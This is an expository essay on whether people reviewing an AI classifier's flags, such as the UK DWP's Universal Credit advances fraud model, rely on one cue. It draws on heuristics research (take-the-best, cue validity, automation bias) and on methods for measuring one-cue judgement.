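# Do People Reviewing an AI Classifier's Output Rely on a Single Cue?

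## What a person reviewing a classifier's output has to go on

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or benefit claims into likely fraud and not. Where a mistake would hurt someone, organisations often have a person, called the reviewer, accept or overrule the category the classifier assigns.

The case for this arrangement depends on the reviewer weighing the evidence. But people who have to decide quickly, or hundreds of times a week, may base each decision on one striking piece of information and ignore the rest. Such a reviewer might do what the program proposes, decide by whether one particular document is there, or react to whatever the screen shows in red.

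### One benefit claim, from score to decision

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a classifier on requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the main working-age benefit, and an advance is early money for someone who has just claimed it and cannot wait for the first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the financial year 2024–25. Its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a December 2025 public record of the system, outlines the steps.

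In an invented example, a 58-year-old man who has lost his job asks for £600. The classifier, trained on past requests and their outcomes, uses data from his claim to produce a score of 0.12, the probability that his request is fraudulent. Someone sets a threshold, the score above which a case goes to a person. The barristers' magazine Counsel reports that staff in the advances system review claimants who score above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.08, the classifier flags the man's request. A flag is the classifier's proposal that a case belongs to the category the organisation is looking for, here fraud. The verdict is the category the classifier assigns, as the reviewer sees it, such as "high risk". The score and threshold are made up because DWP's record gives no threshold and does not name the claim characteristics behind the score.

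An employee then reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. If she approves it, the man typically gets his money a day later than he would have without the check. If she declines it, he can ask again, and his underlying claim to Universal Credit goes forward separately.

At DWP, an employee reviewing a request sees only the case file. The department gives her no risk rating and does not tell her that a model sent the request. It also mixes in requests that the classifier rated low risk. According to its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), DWP does this to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of finding what one expects to find, and to keep track of the fraud that the classifier misses. An employee may still infer something from being asked to review a file, and how much she can infer depends on the proportion of low-risk requests,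 which DWP does not publish.

Other systems show the reviewer much more. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes hiring software whose dashboard may filter out what the program classifies as irrelevant, highlight keywords in an application, and present each applicant's suitability as a ranking or a diagram. In an experiment with 260 people, reported in *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), participants saw a score for each job applicant and could edit it. So a reviewer may have up to four kinds of information: the verdict, the score, an explanation (a note of which features raised the score, such as "bank account opened last week") and the case file.

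### Cues, true flags and false flags

Psychologists use the word "cue" for any information that bears on which category is right. The classifier's verdict is one cue among several, and the man's last payslip is another.

Cues vary in quality, which is usually measured by validity, the share of correct decisions a cue gives when it separates two options. A flag's validity is calculated from all possible pairs of one fraudulent and one honest request in which the classifier flagged only one of the two. It is the share of those pairs in which the flagged request is the fraudulent one. The following count is illustrative, because DWP publishes ratios and no totals. It uses one fact from DWP, that a flagged request is around three times as likely to prove fraudulent as one from the control group, and treats the control group as representative of all requests.

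| 1,000 requests | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 34 | 916 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The classifier has produced six true flags and 44 false ones. The flag picks out the right request in 6 × 916 = 5,496 pairs and the wrong one in 34 × 44 = 1,496, so its validity is 5,496 out of 6,992, or 79%. But honest requests outnumber fraudulent ones by 24 to 1, so even a fairly good cue catches mostly honest people, and 88% of these flags are false. A reviewer who hears that the system is "79% valid" and concludes that the man of 58 is probably a fraudster has confused the flag's validity with the chance that a flagged request is fraudulent. A higher threshold would clear some of the 44 honest requests but would usually also miss some of the six fraudulent ones.

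If the reviewer sees only flagged requests, they all have the same verdict, so it cannot help her tell them apart. If she relied on the verdict alone, she would have to decline all 50.

Cues also differ in salience, meaning how readily they draw attention, regardless of their validity. A red banner is more salient than a line on page four of a tenancy agreement, even if the line is better evidence. Some evidence that salience affects how people treat machines comes from *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka. In three scenario studies, participants read about a computer and a set of gauges that disagreed, in an aeroplane, a car or a nuclear plant, and learned how reliable each source was. With both sources presented on equal terms, they showed no systematic preference for the computer. In a simulated flight task, also in the report, students had to check the gauges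 themselves while an automated aid announced what to do. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong, yet on average they followed 3.92 of its six wrong directives. The comparison suggests that salience made the difference but doesn't prove it, because the tasks were different. The scenario studies also told participants how reliable each source was, which no claims officer is told for every document in a file.

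### Three forms of one-cue review

A person following a one-cue rule decides a case on a single cue and ignores the rest. In the best-known example, take-the-best, she checks cues in order of validity and stops at the first that separates the options. The standard alternative is the weighted-sum rule, in which she multiplies every cue by a weight and adds the results. When a reviewer follows a one-cue rule, the cue she uses matters a great deal.

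She may follow the verdict alone. In that case the classifier's mistakes pass straight through to the claimants, and they fall on whichever group the classifier gets wrong most often. In its fairness assessment, DWP found that the classifier flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, while the flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. Suppose the table above describes the younger group. Then among 1,000 requests from the older group there would be 140 flags, about 10 of them true and 130 false. A reviewer who declined every flagged request would turn away 130 honest older claimants for every 44 younger ones. (DWP has said it will retrain the model.)

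If employees simply followed the classifier's verdicts, DWP would also lose its way of checking the classifier, because it counts a flag as correct when an employee goes on to refuse the payment. If employees refused every flagged request, every flag would count as correct, and the age gap in correct flags would disappear from the statistics while honest claimants went without their money. The published ratios show that this has not happened. Flagged requests from couples were refused at 0.24 times the rate of those from single people. The rate for single people cannot exceed 100%, so the rate for couples cannot exceed 24%, and staff must have approved at least three quarters of the couples' flagged requests. We would expect such approvals if staff never saw the verdict.

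However, approvals on that scale do not prove that anyone weighed the whole file. An employee could approve every request that comes with a payslip and decline the rest. That employee is reviewing one feature of the case, and the resulting errors are the employee's own. Whether this improves on the classifier depends on the feature. If the classifier never took payslips into account, checking for them might clear many of the 44 honest claimants. Checking a feature with no bearing on fraud would clear some of them by luck, along with some of the six dishonest ones. Both kinds of review look like independent judgement to a manager who sees only the decisions, because the reviewer is clearly willing to disagree with the classifier.

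The feature may also be one that nobody should use. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach discuss selective adherence, which means taking an algorithm's advice only when it fits a stereotype. They cite an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants relied more on an algorithm's negative assessment when it concerned a member of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The participants used the verdict together with one feature, the person's ethnicity, which affected how much weight they gave the verdict.

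A reviewer may instead follow whatever the screen highlights. Her cue then changes from case to case, such as a bank account in one file and an address in the next, so her decisions depend on the display rather than on a fixed habit. Suppose the screen highlights the man's new bank account but not a letter in the file from his bank, which explains that he closed a joint account after a divorce. A reviewer who goes by the highlight declines him, but she would approve him if the letter were highlighted instead. Whoever designs the display, or the program that picks the highlights, then has a large influence on the outcome, although the reviewer may sincerely believe that she checked the evidence. If the highlights come from the classifier's own explanation for the flag, they will tend to be reasons for the flag, so following them is close to following the verdict. Kupfer and colleagues raise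 a similar worry about rankings, that recruiters may look only at the top candidates and never reach suitable ones further down.

These differences affect which remedies work. Hiding the verdict, as DWP does, stops people from following it but doesn't help with an employee who looks only for payslips. A better display might help with highlights, but it wouldn't change what that employee does either.

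### How automation bias differs from one-cue review

Much of the research on people who supervise machines concerns automation bias, which is easily confused with one-cue review. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied pilots in simulated flights, gave the definition that later authors still quote. They used the term for errors that arise when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, people rely on the machine's output instead of searching and checking for themselves. There are two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong directive, as when a reviewer refuses one of the 44 honest claimants because of the flag. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. If a reviewer had all 1,000 files and approved 34 of the frauds because they weren't flagged, those would be omission errors.

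The group did not always define automation bias in the same way. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, likewise defined it as the errors themselves, whereas the version that Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach quote from the same group describes a tendency that results in errors. A reviewer who accepts a correct verdict without opening the file has made no error, so she shows automation bias only under the second definition. That definition is more useful for studying review, because the habit is the same whether or not the classifier is right.

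Under either wording, one-cue review can occur without automation bias. Suppose the reviewer sees the verdict "high risk" on the man of 58, notices that he has reported an illness, and approves him at once because in her experience sick claimants are honest. She has overruled the machine on a single cue. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, add that the term applies only if evidence against the automated cue was available. On their account, someone who follows the verdict when nothing in the file contradicts it does not show automation bias, though she too has used one cue.

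Automation bias can also occur when a reviewer uses more than one cue. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of it and defer to the machine anyway. The weak form will often be one-cue review. In the strong form, a reviewer may have read the payslip and the bank's letter and given each some weight, but given the verdict far too much. A reviewer who combines the verdict, the score and the explanation without opening the file also uses several cues, though all of them come from the machine.

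Skitka's scenario results favour the weak form as the usual explanation, since people who could clearly see both sources did not discount the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also gives attention a central role and reports the bias in both novices and experts. Jovchevski and colleagues contrast this with work that attributes the bias to excessive trust in machines, which would produce the strong form too.

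### What remains to find out about reviewers

The records of a working system may not show whether reviewers decide on one cue. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. He did not say how many the model had flagged, so the figure does not give the overall rate at which staff overruled the model. Even that rate would not show what the staff had looked at.

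A reviewer who declines a request because of the classifier's verdict leaves the same record as one who read every page and came to the same view, so the record can't show whether a reviewer relied on the verdict alone. Asking the reviewer may not settle it either, because the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied were prone to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been present.

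If one-cue review is common, it may defeat the purpose of human review. Defenders of human review usually want meaningful human control, which requires that a person's judgement, and not only their presence, shape the decision. An employee who declines all 50 requests because they carry a flag clearly fails to meet that requirement. It is less clear whether an employee who decides on the payslip alone meets it, because she has used her own judgement, and on some sets of cases she may be right more often than a colleague who tries to weigh everything.

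## When one cue decides as well as many

Some theory supports the employee who decides on the payslip alone. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) compared by computer a one-cue rule, take-the-best, with several methods that use all the evidence. They had asked colleagues in statistics and economics to suggest methods that would beat take-the-best, and none did. But no classifier had selected the cases in their test, whereas a reviewer sees cases that a classifier has already picked out, and this changes which cues are worth checking.

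### Take-the-best and its rivals

The contest used a quiz question: which of two German cities has more inhabitants? A person who doesn't know the populations has to go by other facts, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If she follows take-the-best, she proceeds like this:

1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she picks that one. If she has heard of neither, she guesses. If she has heard of both, she goes on.
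2. She recalls what she knows about both cities on the most valid cue.
3. She checks whether the cue discriminates. It does if she knows that one city has the feature and doesn't know this of the other.
4. If the cue discriminates, she stops looking. Otherwise she goes back to step 2 with the next most valid cue.
5. She picks the city that has the feature. If she runs out of cues, she guesses.

Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012), in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, define validity as V = R / (R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong decisions a cue gives when two options differ on it. The football cue has a validity of 87%, because in 87% of the pairs where only one city has a team, that city is larger. Validity doesn't measure how often a cue applies. Being the national capital has a validity of 100% but distinguishes the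 cities in only 2% of the pairs, while having a university has a validity of 71% and distinguishes them in 51%.

The simplest rival to take-the-best is tallying, which counts the features in each city's favour and picks the city with more. The weighted-sum rule multiplies each feature by a weight before adding. Suppose city A has a football team and nothing else. City B has no team but is a state capital with a university and a stop on the Intercity railway. Neither has been the national capital or hosted an exposition, the only two cues with a higher validity than football. Take-the-best picks A because of the football team, without checking the other features. Tallying picks B, by three features to one. The weighted-sum rule, with the validities as weights, also picks B, by 0.77 + 0.71 + 0.78 = 2.26 to 0.87. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call take-the-best noncompensatory because weaker cues,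 however many, cannot override the first cue that discriminates.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge about the 83 German cities of more than 100,000 inhabitants, and tested each on all 3,403 pairs. On average, take-the-best and a weighted sum with validities as weights both gave the right answer 65.8% of the time. Multiple regression (the standard statistical method for finding weights) scored 65.7%, and tallying 65.6%. The scores are low because many of the simulated people knew very little. Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 pieces of information per question, compared with 20 for the other methods. Two further weighted rules scored about 62% because they sometimes favoured a city that the person had never heard of, a problem peculiar to this quiz. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave these rules the first step of take-the-best, the gap closed.

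The contest compared the methods on accuracy and speed. Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed for the contest that people follow take-the-best but did not test this, which would require experiments.

One-cue methods also exist for judging one case at a time, as a claims officer does, instead of comparing two. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite a scheme by the statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues that sorted heart-attack patients into high and low risk with three yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. The scheme was more accurate than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables.

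### Why the weaker cues may change nothing

Oddly, rules that disagree about cities A and B do equally well overall. A small calculation for a single benefit request helps explain why.

Suppose a request is equally likely to be fraudulent or honest, and the reviewer can check three cues. The cues are independent in the sense that, among fraudulent requests and again among honest ones, knowing one does not help her predict the others. A cue's strength is its likelihood ratio, or how many times as common it is in fraudulent requests as in honest ones. The first cue has a ratio of 8 because it is present in eight of nine fraudulent requests and one of nine honest ones. The second has a ratio of 3 (three in four against one in four), and the third a ratio of 2 (two in three against one in three). The reviewer starts with even odds, then multiplies them by each cue's ratio if the cue is present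 and divides by it if the cue is absent.

The hardest case for relying on the first cue is when it points to fraud and the other two point to honesty. The two weaker cues multiply to 6, so the odds still favor fraud by 8 to 6, a 57% chance. So on every request that could reach them, a reviewer who uses only the first cue gives the same answer as one who does the whole calculation.

If the third cue is as strong as the second, the strengths of the two weaker cues multiply to 9, the odds of fraud are 8 to 9, and the chance of fraud drops to 47%. The weaker cues now outweigh the first, so the one-cue reviewer makes a mistake that her colleague avoids. But in 144 typical requests, the two weaker cues both contradict the first in only 17. The first cue is right in eight of those and wrong in nine, so by ignoring the others she gets just one more request wrong than her colleague.

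The table gives the share of correct decisions for these two sets of cues and for a third set whose cues are all equally strong.

| Likelihood ratios | Best cue alone | Tallying | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 2 | 88.9% | 87.0% | 88.9% |
| 8, 3, 3 | 88.9% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 3, 3, 3 | 75.0% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

Whether one cue is enough depends on how unequal the cues are. When one cue is much better than the rest, the others add little, and tallying can even make decisions worse because it gives weak and strong cues the same weight. With three equal cues, a reviewer who stops at the first loses more than nine points.

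Multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the full calculation is a weighted-sum rule. In base 2, the weights for the first set are 3, 1.58 and 1, and the first weight is larger than the other two combined. Katsikopoulos and Martignon (2006), in *Naïve heuristics for paired comparisons*, prove the general result for independent cues. For such cues, a linear rule equivalent to naive Bayes, the method used in the example, is the best possible, and they use this to work out when take-the-best and tallying are also the best possible.

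Luan and colleagues found the same dependence in simulations of groups. The validities of five cues ranged from 0.54 to 0.86 in one environment and only from 0.67 to 0.71 in another. They compared a simulated person who followed take-the-best with groups whose members each checked cues in random order, decided on the first that discriminated, and then took a majority vote. When the cues were very unequal, even a group of 100 was much less accurate than the single person using take-the-best. When they were nearly equal, moderately large groups were more accurate. This is only indirect evidence about a single reviewer, since a vote among people who each use one randomly found cue is a crude way of pooling evidence. In the same simulations, a group whose members all followed take-the-best with the same order of cues was exactly as accurate as one member, because they all made the same decision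 every time. Organisations that add a second checker may therefore gain nothing if both checkers use the same cues in the same order.

Very unequal cues are one of three conditions that help simple rules. The second is dominance, where one option is at least as good as the other on every cue, so the cues need no weighing. The third is cumulative dominance, a looser condition where one option never falls behind as the cues are added up from most to least important. Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* found all three to be common in 51 real data sets. A simple rule can therefore match the accuracy of a weighted sum, and occasionally exceed it.

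### Small samples, and the case for using everything

A simple rule can do better than weighting the cues because a reviewer has to estimate the weights. If she estimates them from 20 past files, they will partly reflect chance patterns in those files, which will mislead her on the next one. Take-the-best requires only the order of the cues, which is easier to get right.

Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, tested this on 63 data sets, from biology to sports. Each method learned from half of the objects in a set and then compared pairs from the other half. Logistic regression (a close relative of multiple regression) was right 74.7% of the time and take-the-best 74.3%. An even simpler rule, which picks the single best cue in the training half and uses only that one, was right 73.4% of the time. That rule is the closest to the employee with her payslips, and it was 1.3 percentage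 points less accurate than logistic regression. Tallying was the least accurate, at 72.5%.

When the methods had only a few examples to learn from, however, tallying was generally the most accurate. So small samples are a good reason to avoid complicated weights, but a weaker reason to look at only one cue, since tallying uses every cue.

Critics object that take-the-best merely hides its complexity in the ordering of the cues. Şimşek and Buckmann quote one estimate that a person would need 30,627 comparisons to establish the order for the German cities. They answer that people can learn a lot from a few examples. If a cue gives the right answer 80% of the time, someone who doesn't know which way it points and goes by one past example will be right on the next case 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). After three examples, she will be right 74% of the time. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and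 Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, answer the same objection by noting that people can order cues without learning the order individually. A claims officer might get hers from a manual or a colleague.

Both replies assume that someone found out which decisions were right, which is not a safe assumption in fraud review. DWP treats refused payments as correct flags, so an employee who learned from its records would learn which cues her colleagues use. If they refuse every request without a payslip, a missing payslip will look like an excellent cue even if it has nothing to do with fraud.

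*Fast, frugal, and rational* (Chater, Oaksford and colleagues, 2003) makes the main opposing case. Chater and colleagues reran the city contest against methods that psychologists already used as models of thinking, including a small neural network and the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar past comparison and repeats its answer. Take-the-best won when there were few examples to learn from and did almost as well as the others when there were many. They concluded that a good score on this task is weak evidence for any method, because nearly every method scores about the same. They also point out that multiple regression, the most prestigious method that take-the-best had beaten, is not a gold standard, because it assumes that evidence adds up linearly.

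Gigerenzer and Goldstein presented take-the-best as proof that good judgement doesn't need the classical norms of probability and logic. Chater and colleagues also object, more philosophically, that we still need those norms to explain why a simple rule works. A bird's wing approximates what an engineer would calculate, and that calculation explains the wing's shape even though the bird calculates nothing. This seems right. In the example with ratios of 8, 3 and 2, looking at one cue was good enough because it always agreed with the full calculation, and we needed the calculation to know that. Anyone defending one-cue review in a particular office has to show that its cues are unequal enough, which can't be learned from the rule itself.

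Cues in a real file also overlap. Katsikopoulos and Martignon found that when cues depend on one another and there are not too many of them, take-the-best tends to be more accurate than tallying, though the reverse can happen. For example, a reviewer's screen might show a verdict of "high risk", a score of 0.12 and a highlighted bank account. If she tallies these, she counts three points for fraud, but all three come from one program analyzing one set of data, so she has learned little more than a colleague who reads only the verdict.

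### Choosing a cue for cases that a classifier has flagged

In round numbers, 100 of every 1,000 requests are fraudulent. The classifier flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 honest ones, so 47% of its 170 flags are right. The reviewer sees only these 170 files and decides using one cue. She accepts the flag if the applicant's bank account is new and overrules it if it isn't. New accounts occur in 80% of the fraudulent requests and 20% of the honest ones. Across all 1,000 requests, this cue has a validity of 94%.

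How well she does depends on whether the classifier has already used the bank account, which these figures don't show. Suppose first that it has no banking data, and that the cue is independent of whatever the classifier does use. Then 80% of the 80 true flags (64) show a new account, and so do 20% of the 90 false ones (18). She accepts these 82 flags, of which 78% are right. She misses 16 fraudulent requests and spares 72 honest applicants.

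The classifier could instead flag only people with new accounts. The figures for the whole population would stay the same if the 80 fraudulent requests with new accounts were the 80 that the classifier flags, and the 180 honest ones included the 90 that it flags by mistake. But every file she reviews would then show a new account, so she would accept all 170 flags. Of these, 47% would be right, the same as before her review, even though she had checked a real piece of evidence in every file.

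The table also includes an intermediate case, where the classifier gives the bank account some weight, so new accounts appear in 90% of the true flags and 60% of the false ones.

| What the reviewer does | True flags accepted | False flags accepted | Share of accepted flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Checks a cue the classifier hasn't used | 64 | 18 | 78% |
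| Checks a cue the classifier has partly used | 72 | 54 | 57% |
| Checks a cue that every flagged case shows | 80 | 90 | 47% |

The cue's validity in the population is 94% in each of the last three rows. But the reviewer needs to know its validity among flagged cases, and in the last row it has none, because no two files on her desk differ on the cue and so R and W are both zero. Journalists have reported that reviewers for one military targeting system check only whether the flagged person is a man. The same would apply to that cue if nearly everyone the system flags is a man.

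Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that in take-the-best, a second cue counts only for what it adds in cases where the first does not discriminate. For a reviewer who sees only flagged files, the classifier's verdict is the first cue, and it never discriminates because it is the same for every file. The reviewer's judgment therefore depends on what the next cue adds.

A score creates the opposite problem from a verdict. Şimşek and Buckmann observe that a cue with many possible values settles almost every comparison when people consider it first. A recruiter comparing job applicants will rarely find two with the same classifier score, so if she uses the applications only to break ties, she will hardly ever read them.

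Şimşek and Buckmann also report a result that seems to be evidence against judging a cue only on the cases that earlier cues left undecided. They compared two ways of ordering cues. One ranked cues by their validity over all the examples, as take-the-best does. The other, which they call greedy, chose each next cue by its validity in the examples that the earlier cues had left undecided. In earlier work on the German cities, the greedy order had fitted the known data better, with 75.6% correct against 74.2%. On new data, however, the plain order did at least as well as the greedy one in 57 of their 63 data sets. This is probably because few examples remain after the first cues, so validity estimates from them are unreliable.

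That is a fair warning about the middle case in the table. To estimate how good a cue is among flagged requests, an organisation needs a decent number of flags whose correctness it has established independently of the reviewers. The warning matters much less at the extreme, because a reviewer who finds the same feature in every file can see, without an estimate, that it doesn't distinguish one from another. Also, no program had selected the cases in Şimşek and Buckmann's data using the cues under test, whereas a classifier does select cases this way.

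Selection can even reverse what a cue indicates. Suppose the classifier flags some requests because they involve a new bank account and a minor oddity, and others because of a much stronger sign that the reviewer doesn't look at, such as contact details from a known fraud. New accounts now occur in 50% of fraudulent requests and 20% of honest ones, so among all requests they still point to fraud. Of the 170 flagged requests, however, 100 might have a new account, with 35 of them fraudulent, and 70 might have an old one, with 45 of them fraudulent. The flagged requests with old accounts are more likely to be fraudulent because they needed the stronger sign to be flagged. A reviewer who accepts the flags on new accounts and overrules the rest will judge 60 of the 170 requests correctly, compared with 80 if she accepts every flag.

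This kind of overlap is probably common. A classifier that learns from past cases will tend to pick up whichever cues worked well in those cases, provided they are in its data, and an experienced reviewer may well have settled on the same ones. The payslip is more likely to be a useful cue for the reviewer if the classifier has never had access to payslips.

Hiding the classifier's verdicts doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the reviewer reviews all 1,000 requests without knowing which ones the classifier flagged, and refuses everyone with a new account. If the classifier flags only people with new accounts, she will refuse all 170 flagged requests and approve 740 of the 830 others. She will therefore agree with the classifier on 910 of the 1,000 requests.

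## How one-cue judgement is detected and measured

An auditor who saw only the bank-account reviewer's decisions might well conclude that she defers to the classifier. Psychologists have better ways to find out what a person bases a decision on, though they developed most of them for judgements that didn't involve a classifier.

### Why agreement settles little

If a reviewer would have reached the classifier's verdict by herself in a share θ of cases, and defers to it in a share α of the cases where she would have disagreed, her rate of agreement is θ + (1 − θ)α. For the bank-account reviewer, θ is 0.91 and α is zero. A colleague who would have agreed on only 70% of requests by herself, and who defers on 70% of the others, also agrees 91% of the time. To tell the two apart we need θ, which we can measure directly by having each reviewer judge some requests with no verdict on the screen.

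θ will often be high because the reviewer and the classifier use the same cues. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) defines an overlap coefficient, the share of the machine's cues that the person also has. At 0.5, half of the machine's evidence is new to her. If a program draws its cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected overlap equals the share of the pool that the person uses, however many cues the program draws. So a reviewer who uses four of the ten facts in a file can expect to share 40% of the classifier's cues, whether it uses five of them or nine.

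Counting has the same weakness as a test of whether someone follows a one-cue rule. Suppose a request has no payslip, a new bank account and an address that nobody can confirm. A reviewer who weighs all three facts refuses it, and so does one who looks only for a payslip. The more the cues correlate, the more often these two reviewers make the same decision.

The adherence rate is the share of a person's decisions that match a rule. Hilbig (2010), in *Precise models deserve precise measures*, tested it on simulated people who judged which of two cities was larger. Some always picked the city they had heard of, a one-cue rule known as the recognition heuristic, which is also the first step of take-the-best. The others used a second cue. Because the people were simulated, Hilbig knew how many followed the one-cue rule. Even under ideal conditions, the adherence rate overstated use of the rule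 by 30 percentage points on average and by as much as 61. Someone who never used the rule could have an adherence rate of 100% if their other knowledge always favoured the city they recognised.

### Eighty refusals in a hundred

One remedy is to look only at cases where the cues disagree. Suppose researchers pick out 100 requests in which the strongest cue, a missing payslip, points to fraud and two weaker cues both point to honesty. A reviewer refuses 80 of them. At least three kinds of reviewer would produce that result, including a one-cue judge who sometimes slips.

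The payslip reviewer considers only the payslip and makes a mistake on 20% of files. Current models of take-the-best include this sort of noise. The version in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) has a choice rule that picks the favoured option with a certain probability, and a lapse rate at which the person picks at random. Either one alone could produce her 20% error rate. She might never lapse but pick the favoured option only 80% of the time, or she might always pick it except when she lapses, on 40% of files, and get half of those right by chance.

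A switcher changes strategy from file to file but applies each one without error. For example, she goes by the payslip alone on 80% of files and tallies all three cues on the other 20%. *A shift in strategy or "error"?* (Davis-Stober and Brown, 2011) gives the example of a diner who orders the cheapest dish on some days and the best one on others.

A weigher uses every cue on every file but weights the payslip very heavily. She treats a missing payslip as multiplying the odds of fraud by 24, and the two weaker cues as dividing them by 3 and by 2. That leaves odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of fraud, and she refuses with that probability.

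Two more sets of 100 requests distinguish them, and the table gives the expected refusals in each. The extra document in the last row is an employer's letter, which divides the weigher's odds by 4.

| 100 requests, all without a payslip | Payslip reviewer | Switcher | Weigher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weaker cues point to honesty | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Two weaker cues also point to fraud | 80 | 100 | 99 |
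| Two weaker cues and the letter point to honesty | 80 | 80 | 50 |

Requests where every cue points to fraud identify the payslip reviewer, because her mistakes don't depend on the other cues. Adding the letter identifies the weigher, because the switcher's tally already favoured honesty and one more document doesn't change it. The number of cases matters too. With 100 requests, chance typically moves a count of 80 by about four in either direction. With ten requests per row, the expected counts in the last row would be eight and five, a difference chance could easily produce.

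Real reviewers may also combine these habits. A switcher who makes mistakes would refuse fewer than 100 requests in the middle row, and with enough mistakes her results would look much like the payslip reviewer's.

### Classifying reviewers by their decisions

In 2003 the psychologists Bröder and Schiffer published a formal version of this reasoning, outcome-based strategy classification. It uses decisions and nothing else:

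1. Researchers list the candidate rules and construct types of case on which those rules give different patterns of answers.
2. Each person decides many cases of each type.
3. For each rule, the researchers estimate an error rate for that person, which is the share of her decisions that contradict the rule. They assume the same error rate for every type of case, except that where a rule predicts a guess they set it at 50%.
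4. They calculate the likelihood of each rule, meaning the probability of her actual decisions if she had followed that rule with that error rate. After a penalty for flexible rules, the rule with the best score wins, provided that it fits acceptably and her error rate is below a limit.

If the weigher refuses exactly as the table predicts, 71 of her 300 decisions contradict the payslip rule, an error rate of 24%. If she were following that rule and making errors at a constant 24%, she would refuse about 76 files in every row. She refuses 80, 99 and 50, which is too uneven for random slips, so the researchers reject the payslip rule for her. They may also have trouble recognising her as a weigher, because the method assumes a constant error rate and she is surer of some files than of others. Later versions of the method relax this assumption.

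Decisions alone cannot separate a one-cue rule from a weighted sum in which the top cue outweighs all the others together, if the person applies both with the same constant error rate, because the two rules always favour the same option. Hilbig (2014), in *On the role of recognition in consumer choice*, had this problem when he reanalysed an experiment in which 62 people chose between a familiar and an unfamiliar brand. A quality rating supported the familiar brand, opposed it or was neutral. Someone who gives familiarity more weight than the rating picks the familiar brand in all three situations, as does someone who ignores the rating, so Hilbig had to put both in one category.

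That category included 16% of participants when the limit for errors was 20%, and 31% when it was 40%. The share who seemed to weight both cues equally was 39% under either limit. A figure for the number of one-cue judges is therefore hard to interpret without the error limit.

Davis-Stober and Brown raise a related problem with the usual penalties for flexibility, which count a model's adjustable numbers. A rule that allows up to 3% errors and the same rule allowing up to 20% each have one such number, the error rate, but the looser version can fit many more patterns of decisions. They instead use normalised maximum likelihood, which divides a model's fit to the actual decisions by the sum of its best fits to every set of decisions that could have occurred. This also lets them compare a single rule with errors against a mixture of rules without errors. In an existing set of choice data,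 they found that a single rule best described some people and a mixture best described others.

Researchers should also check that their procedure identifies the right rule when they already know which rule produced the decisions. In *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, Bröder did this for the method Dhami and Ayton used to evaluate models in their 2001 study of bail decisions. He applied the method to simulated data and showed that its conclusions were not valid. This is unfortunate because bail is one of the closer parallels to benefit review. In both, an official decides each case from a set of facts about a person.

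### Estimating how often one cue decides

Classification methods assign a person to a rule. Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl instead built a model that estimates r, the probability that someone follows recognition and ignores everything else they know. The model is a multinomial processing tree, in which each observed outcome is the end of a branching path and each branch has a probability.

When a participant recognises only one of two cities, she picks it without further thought with probability r. Otherwise she consults her knowledge, which gives the right answer with probability b. So she picks the recognised city with probability r + (1 − r)b when it is the larger one, and r + (1 − r)(1 − b) when it is the smaller one. These probabilities add up to 1 + r, so the researcher estimates r by adding the two observed rates and subtracting 1. The model's other two parameters are a, the probability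 that the recognised city is the larger one, and g, the probability of a correct guess when she recognises neither. Pairs in which she recognises both cities provide a separate estimate of b, which the researcher can use to test whether the model fits.

In Hilbig's simulations, the estimate of r was off by 2 to 8 points on average, depending on the conditions, while the adherence rate was off by about 30. In a real experiment where people also saw other cues, 71% of choices matched the recognition rule, but the model estimated r at 40%. Bröder and Schiffer's method, which, unlike the model, used the cue patterns, assigned about 36% of the same participants to rules of this kind.

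This model was not designed for flags, but its algebra still applies if we treat the flag as the cue. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of true flags and 50% of false ones. Then r is 0.90 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.40, so she follows the flag blindly on 40% of files. On the other 60%, her reading of the file is right 83% of the time.

However, this assumes that she reads true and false flags equally well, which is doubtful. An honest request that misled the classifier may mislead her as well. A reviewer who ignores the flag, reads every file, and judges 90% of the fraudulent requests and 50% of the honest ones correctly would produce the same two rates, so the model would still return 0.40. Similarly, when the cues correlated in Hilbig's simulations, the model overestimated one-cue use among people who rarely relied on one cue. It would help to know how the reviewer judges the same kind of file without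 seeing the classifier's verdict.

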